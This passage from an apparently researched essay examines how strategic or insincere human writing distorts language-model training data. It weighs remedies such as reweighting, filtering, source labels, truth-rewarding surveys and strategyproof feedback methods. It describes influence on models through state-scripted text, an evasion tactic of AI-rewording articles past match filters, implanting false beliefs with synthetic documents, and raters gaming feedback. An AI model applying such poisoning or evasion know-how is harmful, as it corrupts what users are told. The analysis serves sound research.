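| None | 51.0% |
| Right rates of leaving, 20% pretending | 50.0% |
| Right rates of leaving, 10% pretending | 57.0% |
| Right rates of leaving, pretending ignored | 62.2% |

A partial correction can be worse than none, because the two errors had nearly canceled each other. A developer who carefully measured who had left but didn't consider pretending would end up 12 points from the truth. The wrong assumption implies 1,032 original writers, so a developer who knew there had been 1,000 would notice that something was wrong. A forum's membership records could supply that total, but the web as a whole has no such records.

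It is easier to measure how many people leave than how many pretend, because a sincere post and an insincere one can be identical. If the old copies are lawful to use, a researcher can compare an old crawl with a new one to see which writers have gone and read what they used to say. To measure pretending, a developer could compare public posts with anonymous answers from the same people, or run an experiment like the one with different messages beside a text box. Either method would give a rate for only one question, on one site, at one time. Nobody could use the ultimatum experiments, for instance, to estimate how many people on a forum exaggerate their honesty.

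A developer who knew the correct rates could make the two sides equal by counting each pro-A post 1.27 times and each pro-B post 1.32 times. The training data would then have the right proportions, but the lost posts would still be missing and the insincere ones would still be there. If the A holders who left felt more strongly than those who stayed, no weighting of the remaining posts could show that. Developers already repeat some pages and drop others for quality, so reweighting is technically easy, but there appears to be no published test of reweighting a language model's training data to correct for strategic writing.

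### Filtering

A developer can try to find strategic text and remove it rather than reweight it. This addresses only misreporting, and it makes selection worse whenever the filter removes sincere writers' text by mistake.

Such mistakes add up quickly when most writers are sincere. Suppose 50 posts in 1,000 are strategic, and a filter catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the rest. It removes 40 strategic posts and 95 sincere ones, so about 70 percent of the posts it removes are sincere. The mistakes are also unlikely to affect all writers equally. The program that Chu and colleagues trained to spot pages optimized for AI had quite different false-alarm rates for human-written and AI-written pages. Ordinary quality filters can also favor some groups of writers. The one used for GPT-3 tended to rate American high school newspapers higher if they came from larger schools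 in wealthier, more urban areas.

Detection works best when strategic writers copy from one another. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of an open training collection for text that matched about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and another 199,000 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. More than 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent of the total, shared long runs of words with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of pages that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

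Only 12 percent of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked official sites would have missed most of the text, which had spread to other people's pages. But matching can also flag the wrong pages, such as a foreign newspaper article that quotes an official one to criticize it.

To test whether scripted articles affect a model's answers, the researchers gave a 13-billion-parameter model extra pretraining on them. After only 6,400 articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favorably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Waight and colleagues think the influence on existing chatbots has so far been unintentional, because the government wrote the articles for human readers. A government that wanted to influence models deliberately could have an AI reword each article, and matching would then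 find much less of the scripted text.

Once writers know what a filter looks for, those with the most at stake change their text to get past it, while people who post for fun don't. In the basic version of Couto and colleagues' lending model, lenders tend to become strict in response to faked applications, and a strict lender rejects even good applicants unless they spend money on improving their position further. A strict filter could similarly favor careful marketers over ordinary people with something true to say.

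Couto and colleagues found that, in their model, it helps to detect faking better, which lowers the burden on honest applicants, and to tell rejected applicants how they could really improve. The web equivalent of that advice would be to tell site owners that their pages need checkable sources, which help readers even when owners add them for selfish reasons. This works for facts about watering kits, but it is hard to see what a checkable source would be for someone's view of right and wrong.

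### Labeling sources

A developer can also keep the doubtful text and label its source. Suppose 60 percent of people on an anonymous forum say they'd return a lost wallet, while 90 percent say so on a professional networking site. A model trained on both may give some mixture of the two answers. If the developer labeled both sources during training, they could ask the model for the anonymous forum's answer and get 60 percent.

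In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each page of training text by putting its web domain in front. They tested this on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and left the labels out of the last 10 percent of training so the models would also work without them. The labels made training more efficient, with one model reaching the usual performance on a third less data. The labels also gave users some control over the output. When a prompt began with the address of a trivia site, the model scored 60.9 percent on a test of common sense, compared with 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Beginning with Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely.

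Putting an invented address, "factquizmaster.com", in front of questions also improved the answers. This suggests that a seller could exploit the effect by choosing a domain name that sounds like an encyclopedia. Developers could prevent this by replacing addresses with meaningless codes, which should still help because Gao and colleagues found that the labels work mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

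A model without labels has to guess the source from the writing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) puts this as a formula:

P(next word | text) = sum over sources of P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

The last term is the model's guess about the source, which anyone who writes the text can influence. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. A source label replaces this guess. The paper proposes giving the model labels through a separate input that the text can't alter, so that the text can't mislead the model about its source.

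Labels have drawbacks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading when the prompt was short, as chatbot users' prompts often are. A label also records where someone wrote but not why, so a developer still has to decide that the anonymous forum is the more honest of the two. Once people know that a developer trusts a forum, they have a reason to start writing there.

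Warning a finished model about bad text in its training data doesn't work well. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that treated a falsehood as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. It gave the false answer only slightly less often. Plainly absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, were easier to correct. The researchers also tried putting a meaningless marker at the start of each false document. This made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, but the model accepted the claim about as fully as it did without the marker.

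Training on true documents afterward repairs some of the damage. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that this restored correct answers to direct questions but not correct decisions in tasks that depended on those answers. A developer who checked only the direct answers would conclude that the correction had worked. Warnings also don't fully protect against unreliable pages that a chatbot fetches during a conversation. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were told to ignore an unreliable source while summarizing two documents, but none kept it out completely. These experiments all concerned facts. Values may be harder to correct, since there are no true documents to train on.

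### Rewarding honest answers

The remedies so far work with text that has already been collected. A developer could also collect new answers in a way that rewards honesty, which would reduce misreporting among those who take part.

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

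score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own views as a clue to other people's. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of town. In one, 80 percent of people would return a lost wallet, and in the other, 40 percent would. Nobody knows which kind they live in. A woman who would return it takes her own honesty as a sign that she lives among honest people, puts the chance at two in three, and predicts that 67 percent will say they'd return it. Her neighbor, who would keep it, puts the chance at one in four and predicts 50 percent. If the town is large and everyone else answers honestly, these are the scores they can expect for their answers:

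| | Says "return it" | Says "keep it" |
|---|---|---|
| Would return it | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Would keep it | −0.19 | 0.11 |

Each of them does better by telling the truth. The neighbor expects "keep it" to be more common than other people predict, because he knows of one more person who would keep it.

The neighbor loses 0.30 points by pretending. If a point is worth a dollar, he may well be willing to pay 30 cents to look honest. Someone who wants future models to value honesty may be willing to pay it too. The method also assumes that everybody else is honest and that people start with roughly the same beliefs about the world. It requires a survey, because people don't attach predictions to their forum posts. No published study seems to have tested a language model that learned its values from answers collected this way.

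*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) looks at a later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

They show with a small example that current methods don't have this property. The example can be retold with two raters judging two answers, where one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer 1 scores 0.5 on both. Answer 2 scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, their combined satisfaction is 1.0 with answer 1 and 0.75 with answer 2, so the developer picks answer 1. Now the first rater pretends to hate warmth as much as the second likes it. Their reported views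 on warmth cancel, so only brevity counts and the developer picks answer 2. This raises the first rater's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, can do k times worse than the best possible model. Ten raters might get only a tenth of the satisfaction that was possible. This is because, according to voting theory, such a method has to either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and both can turn out badly for everyone else.

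They therefore propose a compromise based on the median. Suppose five raters want warmth to have weights of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last rater says 100 instead of 8, the mean jumps to 23.4 but the median stays at 5. Under some further assumptions, raters have little to gain from lying, and the result approaches the best one as the number of raters and of comparisons per rater grows. The drawback is that the median ignores how strongly a minority feels. If three raters give warmth a weight of 0 and two give it 10, the median is 0, so the preference of those two has no effect.

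These proofs cover a simplified setting, and the main paper includes no experiments on language models. They also assume that raters care only about how the model turns out. A rater who chooses the noble-sounding answer to impress the company isn't trying to change the model, so a strategyproof method gives them no reason to stop.

### Asking people in other ways

Instead of learning values from web text, developers can use representative surveys, which choose people at random rather than relying on whoever posts. Surveys can also reveal gaps in existing models. Comparisons with American opinion polls found that language models poorly represented people over 65, Mormons and the widowed. But people also give survey answers that make them look good, and if people knew that a survey would determine how a chatbot answers questions about immigration, campaigners would tell their supporters how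 to respond. Random selection limits the influence of such campaigns, because supporters can't volunteer for the survey.

Anonymity helps with embarrassing questions. In one old technique, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether they have ever kept money from a lost wallet, and 620 say yes. About 500 of those are due to the coin, and the other 120 or so come from the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so the estimate is about 24 percent. No individual "yes" reveals whether that person kept money. This takes away the motive to look good but not the motive to influence a model, because someone who wants AI to think people are honest can still answer "no" every time.

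Deliberative panels bring together randomly chosen citizens, give them evidence and let them discuss it for several days. They better capture what people think after reflection, which matters if a model should learn people's ideals instead of their habits. But the panels are small, and members speak in front of one another, which encourages grandstanding. A panel known to shape a major chatbot would also attract lobbyists.

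Observing what people choose avoids relying on what they say when nothing is at stake, but people also choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI. Treiman and colleagues found that this change could last after the training ended. People's choices also depend on how much their data counts in the training, so Klockmann and colleagues conclude that developers should build in explicit ethical guidelines instead of adding up people's choices. They admit that it is difficult to decide how citizens in a democracy would get a say in those guidelines.

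A clear advantage of written principles is that anyone can read them and argue with them. They can also change a model's behavior, as Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution did. But they are open to a different kind of influence, since people who know that a document matters will press for changes to it. A model also can't tell from a principle such as "be fair" whether $3 out of $10 is a fair offer. Unless the developer spells that out, the model has to infer what "fair" means from its other training data, including the web.

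Comparing several sources is safer than relying on one, because people have different reasons to distort each. If people praise artists' rights much more in forum posts than in anonymous answers, they may be writing for show. If an anonymous survey, a panel and people's purchases all agree, a single motive is less likely to explain the agreement.

### Keeping people in the dark

If reflexivity comes from knowing about training, a developer could try not telling anyone. Secrecy would in principle prevent both selection and misreporting. It has partly existed by accident, since about half of regular chatbot users in the 2024 British survey didn't know their data could be used.

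The case against training on people's writing in secret is strong. People can't opt out of a use they haven't heard of. Hutiri and colleagues argue that the present system already amounts to "opt-in by default", and that poor information about datasets keeps creators from finding out whether a model was trained on their work. A company that secretly trained on people's posts would also offer neither of the protections volunteers get when researchers mislead them in experiments, where an ethics board normally has to approve the deception and the volunteers learn the truth afterward. The company would risk breaking the law in the European Union, where data protection rules generally require companies to tell people how they use personal data, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

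Secrecy would probably also fail to prevent the distortion, because people react to what they suspect as well as to what they know. In a 2015 survey of 900 people in five countries, cited by Klockmann and colleagues, 97 percent worried about misuse of their data, even though many weren't sure what companies collected. Marketers and governments would keep writing for models because they try to find out what works, so secrecy would mostly keep sincere writers uninformed. If the secret came out, people could keep reacting even after the practice ended. Digital artists were still posting less on DeviantArt a year after the company reversed its policy.

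Telling people that their data will be used for training may distort it less than developers fear. In the experiments with consent notices, most people skipped the details and hardly changed how they played. A developer could also ask permission to use a random sample of someone's posts without saying in advance which ones. People would then know what they had agreed to without knowing which posts to polish.

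Using music as their case study, Hutiri and colleagues propose a system that would give creators more control over how a model uses their work. It would check each user's request against conditions that rights holders have set, so a musician could allow her style in a school project but not in an advertisement. This wouldn't make anyone write more honestly, but it might reduce selection bias, because people who can set conditions have less reason to withdraw all their work. Nobody has yet measured whether it does.
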